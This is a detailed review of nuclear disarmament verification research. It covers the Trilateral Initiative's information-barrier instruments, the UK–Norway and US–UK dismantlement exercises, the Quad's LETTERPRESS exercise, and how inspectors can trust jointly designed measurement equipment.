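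The parties chose to accept plutonium in its secret form, including intact components, without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. Inspectors had to establish only that a sealed container held a substantial amount of plutonium suitable for weapons. The parties could have accepted only material that the owner had already converted into a form without secrets, but Shea warned that conversion might take decades. They could also have let inspectors follow warheads from the moment technicians removed them from their missiles, but Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that confirming the identity of warheads would have raised much greater security concerns.

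### One test, step by step

The working group first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything secret, and found none. It decided to keep the IAEA's familiar instruments and hide their readings behind an information barrier. Inspectors would learn whether the contents of a container had three attributes:

- plutonium is present
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in plutonium for weapons
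- the mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design, which the parties called AVNG. The host places the sealed container in a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One is a gamma-ray spectrometer, which detects plutonium by the energies of its gamma rays and measures the ratio of the two isotopes from the relative strength of their signals.

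Gamma rays are a poor guide to mass because dense plutonium absorbs most of those that start deep inside it. The second detector therefore counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms occasionally split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. The instrument can estimate the amount of plutonium-240 from how often neutrons arrive in groups, and the isotope ratio then gives the amount of plutonium-239. For example, 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06 imply 2 kilograms of plutonium-239.

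Computers in a shielded cabinet make these calculations and compare the results with the agreed thresholds. They send only a yes or no for each attribute through a one-way data link, and the inspector sees a green or red light. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a device called a security watchdog cuts the power.

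The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can test it on unclassified plutonium and see all the readings. The watchdog sends no signals to the measuring equipment, apart from controlling its power, so the equipment should behave the same way in both modes. This gives inspectors some reason to trust the lights, if they can trust the electronics.

Inspectors would need to test only a sample of the containers in a store. The working group assumed that the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored material could signal a strategic change, and planned its samples around that figure without formally adopting it. If the host had tampered with 10 of the 1,000 containers in a store, inspectors who tested 205 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of testing at least one of those 10. In a store of 10,000 containers with 100 altered, they would need to test about 227 for the same chance.

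### Demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov

American laboratories built the first information barriers. *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001) traces the work from a December 1997 demonstration at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where the barrier existed only in software. In June 1999 the Los Alamos laboratory showed a prototype with a physical barrier.

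Some faults in the prototypes appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could see no diagnostic information, and they spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a display that would show error codes only to the host. Inspectors would then have needed assurance that the host was not using the display to interfere with the test.

On 16 August 2000, Russian officials came to Los Alamos to see a second prototype measure a real weapon component. The demonstration was formally separate from the Trilateral Initiative, but many of the same experts took part. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the object was a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Americans tested it for six attributes, the original three plus symmetry, the absence of plutonium oxide, and age. The age test checked whether the plutonium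 dated from before 1997, when a bilateral agreement began to keep newly produced plutonium out of weapons. The Americans set the mass threshold at 500 grams because the US government had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much.

The operators began in open mode with two unclassified samples, an asymmetric set of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, each of which lacked at least one of the attributes. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit, which passed. The Russian delegation chose one of the earlier samples for a second measurement in secure mode, to check that the lights showed the same result. Finally, the operators showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and the visitors examined the equipment.

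The demonstration was good evidence that an instrument could measure a real pit without revealing classified information, but weaker evidence that it would detect cheating. The Americans had built the equipment and supplied the pit, and the visitors could not independently verify what was in the container.

The Russian version, AVNG, took much longer. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) records that all three parties contributed to the initial design, the United States paid for the system and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built it. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes its first showing to a joint audience, at Sarov in June 2009, seven years after the Initiative had ended.

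The institute had made four plutonium samples with known mass and isotope ratio. It also had an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Over three days the system showed the correct lights for every item the operators measured. A 3.5-kilogram sample passed all three tests, including a 2-kilogram mass threshold. The operators also opened a door, cut the power and pressed the emergency button, and the system shut down safely each time. The published sequence of runs omits the fourth sample, which weighed 2 kilograms and had an isotope ratio of 0.10. That sample lay on both thresholds, so it would have shown how the instrument handled a borderline case. The demonstration used no weapon component. The operators simulated one by filling in a groove that marked a container as unclassified.

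The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they followed events by telephone and watched videos each afternoon. To confirm that the videos were new, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show in that day's video.

### What a green light proves

Secrecy limits which attributes the parties can use and where they can set the thresholds. *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000), a Los Alamos paper, sets out four requirements for an attribute. It should help separate the items inspectors want from other material, and an instrument should be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The two sides must be able to discuss it without disclosing secrets, and measuring it should put as little secret information as possible at risk.

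The limit on the isotope ratio was a compromise between these requirements. The American definition of weapons-grade plutonium was public, but Russia regarded its own as sensitive, so the designers of the Los Alamos demonstration chose 0.1, which was not taken directly from either definition. The limit also suited the instrument. A short measurement could be wrong by perhaps 10 per cent, but this would rarely matter, because American weapons plutonium was well below the limit and typical reactor plutonium, at about 0.25, was well above it. However, plutonium with a ratio of 0.09 would also pass, whether or not either country would choose it for a weapon.

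The mass threshold has to be low enough to conceal the true mass. If it is 2 kilograms, a container with 2.1 kilograms and one with 4 kilograms both get a green light. A thousand green lights would therefore prove that a store contains at least 2 tonnes, but not how much more. This uncertainty is the basis of Glaser and colleagues' objection to known thresholds. It is smaller if the owner first casts the plutonium into pieces of a standard, public weight. Russia planned to melt its pits into 2-kilogram balls, while the United States wanted to submit its pits whole.

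An object can also have every attribute on the list without being a weapon component. Johnson acknowledges that other plutonium can meet several of the criteria. Plutonium from an American plant for converting old pits would still be old, plentiful and weapons-grade, and only a test of its shape would reliably distinguish it from an intact pit. The Trilateral Initiative's three attributes did not include shape. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, add that the list itself may be sensitive because it has to describe real warheads. They were developing a competing method, but Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) also had doubts about the approach. In 2000 it thought radiation measurements alone were unlikely to be robust enough to authenticate warheads under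 a global treaty.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the host is claiming. Under the Trilateral Initiative, a false component could pass only if it contained more than the minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, which the host would then permanently give up. Inspectors would be mistaken about the plutonium's origin, but it would still have left the military stock. In warhead dismantlement, the same substitution would let a state with spare plutonium keep the warhead.

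Defenders of attribute tests can reply that these tests need no classified reference item, whereas a template test needs one that inspectors must trust without being able to examine. Langner and colleagues required that inspectors be able to calibrate and check the attribute system with unclassified plutonium, which they could measure in full. Inspectors can then see for themselves that the instrument gives correct answers. However, these samples may be quite unlike the components in the store, and Langner and colleagues found that the lack of representative material made it harder to establish confidence in the prototypes. They recommended more computer simulation to compensate.

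### What remained unfinished in 2002

In September 2002 the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told its general conference that the preparatory work was largely complete. The working group, assessing its own work, reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. Several practical questions were still open.

The group had developed methods for plutonium but, as Cliff and colleagues note, had done no particular work on uranium, the other main weapon material. It had not settled what should happen after a red light, including how to resolve the anomaly and how to treat the remaining items in the store. The parties had also not agreed on who would pay for the inspections.

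The inspectors also needed a way to authenticate the equipment. In Field Test 34, the organisers had staged 187 deceptions in laboratory tests of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors detected seven, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. The working group preferred that the host build several identical systems, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the others under seal.

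The project ended for political reasons before the parties could resolve these questions. Shea recalls that by November 2001 the two governments were close to settling a model verification agreement. But the Bush administration had declined to support a disarmament agenda adopted at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2000 review conference, which included the Initiative, and the Putin government was less supportive than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian agreement in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away from the Initiative. Russia's representative on the IAEA's board, Mikhail Ryzhov, asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement based on the Initiative but did not get it.

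In 2002 the two governments declared the Initiative a success and closed it, leaving each state to reach its own agreement with the IAEA. Rockwood and Shea argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for such agreements, including with other nuclear-weapon states.

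## The UK–Norway dismantlement exercises

Under the Trilateral Initiative, inspectors would have started with plutonium already sealed in a container. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied the stage before that, to learn whether inspectors could follow a weapon through dismantlement when the host would not let them watch the disassembly. They built a mock bomb and a mock weapons laboratory and acted out an inspection.

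### Why Norway took part

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2005 review conference, Britain offered to work on verification with any member state without nuclear weapons. Norwegian specialists then reviewed the studies Britain had already published. Cliff and colleagues report that the reviewers found some "technological opportunism", meaning that the British had started from the tools available rather than from what inspectors needed to find out. The reviewers also wanted states without nuclear weapons to help design inspection equipment from an early stage.

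In early 2007, scientists from four Norwegian institutes met British defence officials and staff from AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, had helped start the talks and became the independent observer. The Norwegians wanted to learn how a country without nuclear weapons could strengthen confidence in another country's disarmament. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), no nuclear-weapon state had attempted such research with a non-nuclear-weapon state before.

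The treaty bans passing on weapon design information, but the two countries could still discuss seals, cameras and inspection procedures. Both governments used only unclassified information. As further precautions, they held the first exercises at a Norwegian nuclear site set up to represent a generic weapons complex, and used a source of radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. They also swapped roles, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host and Britain as the inspector, because the Norwegians knew no warhead secrets they could reveal.

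The swap also limited what the exercises could show. Cliff and colleagues note that the Norwegians did not know which details of a real dismantlement line are critical, so they protected whatever seemed most worth protecting. The exercises tested procedures for protecting information, but could not show that those procedures would have protected the critical details of a real line.

### Bargaining over access, December 2008

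In the exercise scenario, the nuclear-armed "Kingdom of Torland" declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited the "Republic of Luvania" to verify the dismantlement of one. The British inspectors visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate how they would monitor the work. The hosts showed them six areas, from the explosives stores to the final repository (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009).

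The hosts agreed to many requests only "in principle", which left them free to change their minds. This was reasonable because details that are harmless separately can become sensitive in combination, so a host may want to see all the inspectors' requests before giving final approval to any.

The hosts refused outright one of the inspectors' requests, to measure the bare bomb with an information barrier. This would have shown that the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in its container. The hosts suspected a ploy to get a longer look at the casing, and the inspectors admitted that this was part of their motive. British participants thought that a real host would probably have refused too.

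Hosts also cited safety rules, which are strict wherever people handle explosives and radioactive material. Cliff and colleagues add that a cynical host could use such rules to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas. An inspector who does not know the site would struggle to tell a genuine rule from a pretext.

The two teams ended the visit with an agreed text, but it lacked detail. The planners filled the gaps by writing minutes of an imaginary follow-up meeting, but many of the British players later admitted that they had not read the minutes. When monitoring began in June, the teams still had many points to negotiate. The British would have liked a second preparatory visit.

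### One bomb, followed through the building

The dismantlement took several days in June 2009, and the inspectors had to infer what had happened from the checks they could make around the work.

| Stage | What inspectors could see | What stayed hidden | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bomb arrived | The dismantlement rooms | Tools under covers | Sweeps with gamma and neutron detectors, then seals on the inside of the rooms |
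| Arrival | The outer casing (a few inspectors only), then a closed container | The inside of the bomb | Censored documents with serial numbers, and a green light from the information barrier |
| Dismantlement | The entrances and exits | All work on the bomb | Radiation checks on everyone and everything crossing the perimeter, and cameras on ceilings and unused doors |
| After each stage | Closed containers | Their contents | The information barrier for the container said to hold the plutonium core, ordinary detectors for the others |
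| Overnight | The interim store | The core in its container | Seals and tags |
| The end | The container entering a monitored store | The core | A final sweep of the empty rooms |

The inspectors worked by elimination. If the rooms held no radioactive material at the start, and everything that left apart from the declared container was clean, the material had to be in that container or still in the rooms. The final sweep ruled out the rooms. Shielding could hide material from a detector, so the inspectors checked for both gamma rays and neutrons, which made concealment harder.

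The hosts controlled the inspectors just as closely. They took away phones and watches, searched the team with a metal detector, and supplied all the equipment for the secure area. They also issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. The inspectors could use their own computers in an office outside the secure area.

The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether anyone had swapped one. They covered each seal with glue containing glitter, which set in a random pattern, and photographed it. Later they took a second photograph and switched rapidly between the two images on a screen to make any difference stand out. The method worked well, but it took a long time and some seals peeled off the painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The covered tools were also a problem because the technicians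 needed to use them and the inspectors could not seal them, and a cover could have hidden a shielded container.

At one point the inspectors found disturbed seals. An employee who had not been briefed on the exercise had pulled on a door. Camera footage cleared up the matter, but the cameras existed only in the exercise's script. The incident showed why inspectors want a second layer of evidence, without testing whether real cameras would have provided it.

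The hosts made mistakes too. They had too few staff to escort the inspectors and help with the technical work, and at times inspectors were alone with the containers. The agreed plan was for host staff to take every measurement, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all. At a real weapons plant, this could have exposed the information the rules were meant to protect.

### What the inspectors could conclude

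The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared bomb and its containers had passed through the whole process. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" in the equipment, the procedures and the host's security, and noted that nobody had a way to measure confidence.

They also accepted that the inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Arms controllers call this the initialisation problem. The information barrier used in 2009 could detect only the presence of the declared radioactive material, and a host can easily forge documents. Even a perfect chain of custody guarantees only that the object at the end is the one the inspectors first saw, and that object could be a fake.

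Cliff and colleagues concluded that the chain of custody had started too late. They suggested that inspectors might watch the host remove the warhead from its missile or aircraft and follow it from there. This would make a hoax harder, because the host would have to put a fake warhead on a weapon in service ahead of time. But inspectors would need access to operational bases, where the host has other secrets to protect.

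The claim of high confidence has a more basic weakness, because no one tried to cheat, unlike in Field Test 34. The 2009 visit gave evidence that an honest host would pass (completeness), but almost none that a cheating host would be caught (soundness). The two governments acknowledged that the host could have diverted material at several points. They doubted that it would take the risk, because the opportunities were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. But Torland had nine more bombs to dismantle, and elsewhere in the paper the governments warned that a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness in the seals over time.

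Cliff and colleagues also attribute part of the inspectors' confidence to the hosts' openness. Inspectors should be wary of this, because a cheating host could be just as friendly.

### A stricter host, December 2010

The Norwegian site was not high-security, so the hosts had applied the security rules lightly. In December 2010 the exercise moved to a low-security building within an AWE site, and the two countries took the roles they would have in reality, with the UK as host and Norway as inspector. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, the planners told the British hosts to put security first, to respond to requests without volunteering help, and to act as if they had little experience of inspections. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had worked for the OPCW.

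The inspectors expected a full briefing and plans of the buildings. The hosts would not release maps or let anyone take a GPS reading. Because the bomb's container was part of its physical protection, they also refused to describe how the container was built. They limited each visit to the storage building to four people and 75 minutes. The official reason was explosives and radiation rules, but the hosts also found small, short visits easier to control.

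The teams then discovered that they disagreed about what "facility" meant. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only time in the room with the container, but the hosts included the time everyone spent changing into protective clothing, which used up much of the visit.

The inspectors had more success with the seals. They picked two sets at random from the hosts' stock, so the hosts could not have known in advance which seals they would pick. The inspectors took one set away to pull apart, and the hosts applied the other to the container. But both sides lost sight of the second set at times before the hosts applied it, so neither could be sure it was still the set the inspectors had chosen.

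By the end, the inspectors had seen the container and checked its seals, but they could not identify the routes by which material might leave, and their confidence was low. The planners attributed this partly to the adversarial atmosphere and recommended a cooperative host. That is plausible, but the planners had changed the host's attitude, the strictness of the site and the nationality of both teams at the same time, so the effect of the host's attitude can't be isolated. The inspectors were also on a first visit, so the most useful comparison is with December 2008, not with the monitoring visit of 2009.

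Norwegian participants later said the exercise had convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues described were genuine, according to Plant's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British and Norwegian governments advised states to agree detailed procedures and definitions well before a visit, because a cautious host will restrict an improvised one. They also suggested that hosts ask why each piece of information is secret. A state might disclose some details of a building's physical protection, for example, and then change its security arrangements to compensate, but it could not compensate for disclosing a warhead design.

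From 2013 the two countries worked with King's College London on student exercises that examined confidence more systematically. The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. They controlled the technical information and human factors in each exercise, and used questionnaires, interviews and observation to track how these affected the inspectors' assessment. By April 2015 they had run six exercises, with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

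### The American and British exercises

Britain had meanwhile been doing similar work with the United States, largely out of public view. A 1958 defence agreement lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear information, so they could use real weapons plants, and any secrets revealed by a failed method would stay between them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration described four joint exercises in a 2015 report.

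In 2002 an American team visited the British warhead plant at Burghfield. Minor issues in the negotiations led to mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The British let selected staff answer the visitors' questions, and none revealed a secret. When the British visited the American plant at Pantex in 2006, staff gave scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees. The scripts reduced the risk of a leak but made the answers less convincing. The organisers concluded that they could not have provided the same access to people without security clearance, which most inspectors from a non-nuclear state would lack.

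A third exercise, at Burghfield in 2008, covered the dismantlement of two types of warhead. Several parts were only notional; for example, an American physicist carried out the information barrier's function by hand. In November 2011, after 18 months of preparation, the two countries went further and dismantled a detailed mock-up with simulated explosives and real fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion). They worked inside a "room within a room", an enclosure of tamper-indicating panels with its own cameras, seals and radiation detectors. The enclosure gave inspectors a smaller space to check than a whole building and addressed the trouble the 2009 inspectors had sealing walls.

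The American and British experts defined dismantlement as the separation of a warhead's fissile material from its high explosive, and set out what inspectors could measure to confirm it. Inspectors can fairly easily show that the fissile material container holds some fissile material. Showing that the explosives container holds none is harder, because shielding can block the signal. The most telling measurement would show that *all* the warhead's fissile material was in the right container, but the technology for this was not fully developed. Without it, inspectors have to work by elimination, as they did in Norway, and look for fissile material everywhere else. According to the report, even defining "everywhere" is difficult.

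### Four countries at a former bomber base

In 2015 the American, British, Norwegian and Swedish governments formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first major exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes a scenario that ran from the removal of warheads from deployment to their delivery for dismantlement. This covered the earlier part of the chain of custody, which Cliff and colleagues had found missing in 2009. The inspectors also monitored warheads that were to stay in service and compared them with those due for dismantlement.

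The organisers used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb. Two weeks of play in original buildings made the exercise more realistic than those in Norway. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), who took part in the partnership, judged in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that the multinational inspection team had succeeded within the scenario, and that states with and without nuclear weapons had both contributed.

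According to Hiroshima for Peace, the four countries later planned separate work on verification strategies and technologies, and then a joint product, possibly including an exercise, in the review cycle that followed. They have since held another exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority reports that about 40 people took part, in a disused facility that stood in for a plant where a state makes and dismantles weapons, and that earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections. A separate partnership of 25 countries has also run dismantlement exercises, the first in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

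### Research or performance?

Most accounts of the British work come from people close to it. Cliff and colleagues were more critical than the two governments about the hosts' loss of control and the late start to the chain of custody. But they worked for VERTIC, which advised the project as well as observing it, and Reistad and colleagues listed public diplomacy among its tasks. Anderson and colleagues reviewed the wider British programme for British Pugwash, a group that works towards the abolition of nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence invited the review and gave them significant access to its work. British Pugwash had a stake in good verification because it feared that opponents of disarmament could otherwise easily dismiss agreements as ineffective.

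Plant, who had also presented some of the project's technical work, asked in 2019 whether the project was meant to make disarmament possible or to make Britain look committed to it. In 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". That March, more than a quarter of Labour MPs had voted against their own government's plans to keep nuclear weapons, and the research gave ministers something to offer the sceptics. Plant thinks this was a significant motive but not the whole explanation, because the ministers involved seem to have found it hard to decide to keep the weapons.

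His stronger evidence is about money and commitment. He estimates the research budget at £2–3 million a year, which he says is less than 0.01 per cent of government spending on nuclear weapons. That percentage appears to compare one year of research with ten years of weapons spending, which he gives as more than £40 billion. The annual share is up to about 0.075 per cent, which is still tiny. Britain had also funded no technical research on the subject outside AWE's control, while the United States was giving university groups about $5 million a year.

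Plant also saw signs of caution as the exercises came closer to real treaties. The Quad first promised a model verification protocol, which negotiators could have adapted for a treaty, but by 2018 it promised only model strategies. The US government quickly publicised LETTERPRESS, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) shows, but Plant noted in 2019 that the partners had still not published a detailed report on it.

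The work with the United States is the best evidence against the charge that Britain was acting only for show. Britain put far more effort into it than into the Norwegian project, and did not acknowledge it publicly until Barack Obama's second term. A government interested only in appearances would have had little reason to hide its most serious work. But this also supports Plant's view that the early UK–Norway exercises mattered more for who took part than for their technical results. He regards that as an achievement, because so many people now take for granted that states without nuclear weapons should help to verify disarmament.

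Plant proposed that Britain show it was serious by allowing for inspections in the design of its new warhead facilities. This would be much easier than adapting finished ones, where walls, safety limits and secret equipment that no one had planned with inspectors in mind had hindered every exercise. When he wrote, Britain had promised only to consider how its new assembly and dismantlement building at Burghfield "might help" future verification.

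## The UK–Norway information barrier and the problem of trusting the equipment

The inspectors in the 2009 exercise could not look inside the bomb's containers, so they relied on an instrument with a green light and a red one. Britain and Norway had started designing it together in 2007, the first time a state without nuclear weapons had helped to develop an information barrier. Because inspectors would see only a coloured light, both countries considered joint design essential for each side to have confidence in the result. Reistad writes in *Disarmament Verification* that the project aimed to learn how two parties can build and keep joint confidence in the same equipment.

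### The instrument and its first test

A germanium crystal detects gamma rays and measures their energies precisely. A box of electronics records the energies and runs a fixed analysis to check whether they match the material the host has declared. A green light means the declared material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The software deletes the measurements as soon as the light comes on.

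AWE built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another to the same design. They used standard commercial components and laid them out so that an inspector could easily spot an unauthorised change. Each prototype is light, runs on batteries and consists of separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and then examine it thoroughly. After a measurement, they could still check every module except the one that processes the data.

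Both prototypes first looked for cobalt-60, the substitute for plutonium in the mock bomb. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, using a substitute let the two teams discuss all the technical problems freely. They tested the prototypes in May and June 2009 and then took them to the exercise. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), a report by one of the Norwegian institutes involved, records that the inspectors used the system four times and got a green light each time. But the cobalt was in the container each time, and the inspectors checked the other containers with ordinary detectors, so the visit never tested whether the system would show a red light when it should. The teams also only pretended to certify and authenticate the equipment.

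### From cobalt to plutonium

After 2010 the partners adapted the instrument to check that plutonium was present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The Trilateral Initiative used the same isotope test with the ratio inverted. The adapted instrument did not check mass, so a green light did not show that a container held enough plutonium for a weapon. NORSAR had explained in 2012 that a barrier can apply a mass threshold only if the host has given some indication of the mass, and that the host has to weigh this disclosure against secrecy and non-proliferation.

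In autumn 2012 the partners took the instrument to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of hundreds of grams with various isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, attended. The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested it on internationally recognised standard samples. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that they had used the results to estimate how often the instrument would give a wrong answer in a laboratory.

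They considered it harder to interpret a result from an unknown object at a real site, partly because most objects in a store will probably be genuine. If an instrument gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and one container in a hundred is false, it will on average show a red light for about five genuine containers in every hundred, and probably for the false one too. A container that triggers a red light therefore has only about a one-in-six chance of being false. Repeating the measurement removes random errors, but not errors that recur every time, such as those from radiation elsewhere in the building.

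The partners also wrote the software in two versions to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but a compiler has to translate it into the binary code that the processor runs. The other is in assembly language, which is harder to read but much closer to the binary code, so the inspector has less translation to check.

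The partners published the method, which allowed other scientists to look for faults in it. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed measurements from the instrument's development. It found a few discrepancies in how the software fits the peaks in a gamma-ray spectrum, and concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to data from used reactor fuel. Its results agreed well with those of an established analysis program, with some discrepancies where other radioactive isotopes were present. Reistad and Hustveit had both worked on the UK–Norway project, so some of the criticism came from within it.

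Norway and the United Kingdom described the instrument as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, praised the project's documentation, which includes circuit diagrams, a parts list and the Ada software, but identified practical problems. Germanium detectors need extreme cooling, which is awkward in the field. The instrument also relies on two modern microcontrollers, small computers on single chips, whose internal designs the manufacturer does not publish. The partners could therefore document every connection on their circuit boards but not everything inside the chips.

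### Who has the last look

Los Alamos scientists MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that it is fairly easy to satisfy either side alone. The trouble is that each side wants the last private inspection of the unit, the host to certify it and the inspector to authenticate it. Whichever side goes first has to worry about what the other did afterwards.

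Trust in the equipment depends first on who builds it. In the IAEA's civilian inspections, the inspectors usually design the equipment and the host checks it. In the Los Alamos demonstration of 2000, the American hosts built the system and the Russian visitors had only a limited chance to examine it. When the two sides design the equipment together, both know every part from the start, and neither may include a "black box", a component the other does not fully understand.

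Both sides benefit from most of the design rules, which call for simple circuits, few functions, replaceable modules and complete documentation. The host also wants a unit that holds no secrets when the power is off and reveals none when it breaks down. The inspector cares more than the host about enclosures that would reveal tampering, because the unit will be in the host's building.

Joint design gives the inspector much less assurance about the unit once the host holds it. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues at Princeton examined this stage in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop. They assumed the host would probably supply the components and load the software. A host that wanted to cheat could add a hidden function during design, manufacture,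 assembly or shipping. They thought manufacture was the hardest stage to police, because some changes to a chip are extremely difficult to find, and a hidden function might stay inactive while the inspector tests the unit.

After the measurement, the host has a strong reason never to return the unit, because it may still hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser list the flash memory built into the main microcontroller of the UK–Norway instrument as a possible leak, since it keeps its contents without power. If the host overlooked such data and returned the unit, it could not undo the disclosure. But if the host keeps the unit, the inspector cannot examine it after the measurement, when an examination would be most useful because a hidden function might have operated only during the inspection.

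MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge an apparent imbalance, since the host demands total confidence and the inspector only "appropriate" confidence. They give two reasons why this may matter less than it seems. Most agreements are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position can expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. Either side can also veto a design it does not trust. The first reason does not help a country such as Norway, which has no warheads for the other side to inspect. The second is stronger, although a veto leaves the parties without an instrument.

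In practice the host's needs have tended to come first. Kütt and Glaser quote the manual for an American information barrier, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which says that protecting classified information takes priority and that the host must therefore provide the equipment. They also quote a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

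### Choosing units at random

The standard answer, which the Trilateral Initiative's working group had also preferred, is to let inspectors take apart a copy that has never measured a secret object. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron set out a procedure with six steps:

1. The two sides design the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies for use.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. Both sides put their seals on the rest, which serve as spares.
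4. The inspectors take their copies apart in their own laboratory and compare them with the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host does not know which units the inspectors will choose, so tampering is risky. Suppose the host presents ten units, and the inspectors pick one for the measurement and three to take apart. If they can recognise any altered unit they open, the chances are as follows.

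| Altered units among the ten | Chance that an altered unit makes the measurement and the inspectors find none | Chance that the inspectors find an altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

Even if the inspectors opened all nine remaining units, a host that had altered only one of the ten would have a one-in-ten chance that the altered unit was the one used for the measurement. A larger batch reduces this chance but requires building more units. A host that cheats at several inspections would need the altered unit to be chosen every time to avoid detection.

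These figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise an altered unit. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States divides authentication into three assurances: that the builders assembled the system as designed, that it functions as designed, and that it has no hidden features that would let false items pass. Taking copies apart gives good evidence of the first, but it helps with the third only as far as the inspectors' laboratory can detect hidden features. If every copy has the same undetectable flaw, it makes no difference which ones the inspectors choose.

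Testing a unit's functions is also difficult. Inspectors would ordinarily test a detector with a radioactive source unknown to the detector's builders. For a plutonium instrument, this would require several kilograms of plutonium on the host's premises, and it is hard to see how inspectors could put such a source in place without the host knowing which one it was. MacArthur and colleagues suggest using a generator that imitates the detector's electrical signals, which would test everything except the detectors. In 2012 they knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host could allow.

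MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues caution in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection does not solve every problem of trust. They write that it "changes the problem" by letting inspectors examine their copy in a place where they have time, tools and privacy. But inspectors then have to be sure that neither their copy nor the one in use has changed since they chose them. The copy in use may be a large machine in a building far inside the host country. During the 2010 exercise, the British and Norwegian teams lost sight of a set of randomly chosen seals, which were much smaller and stayed on the same site.

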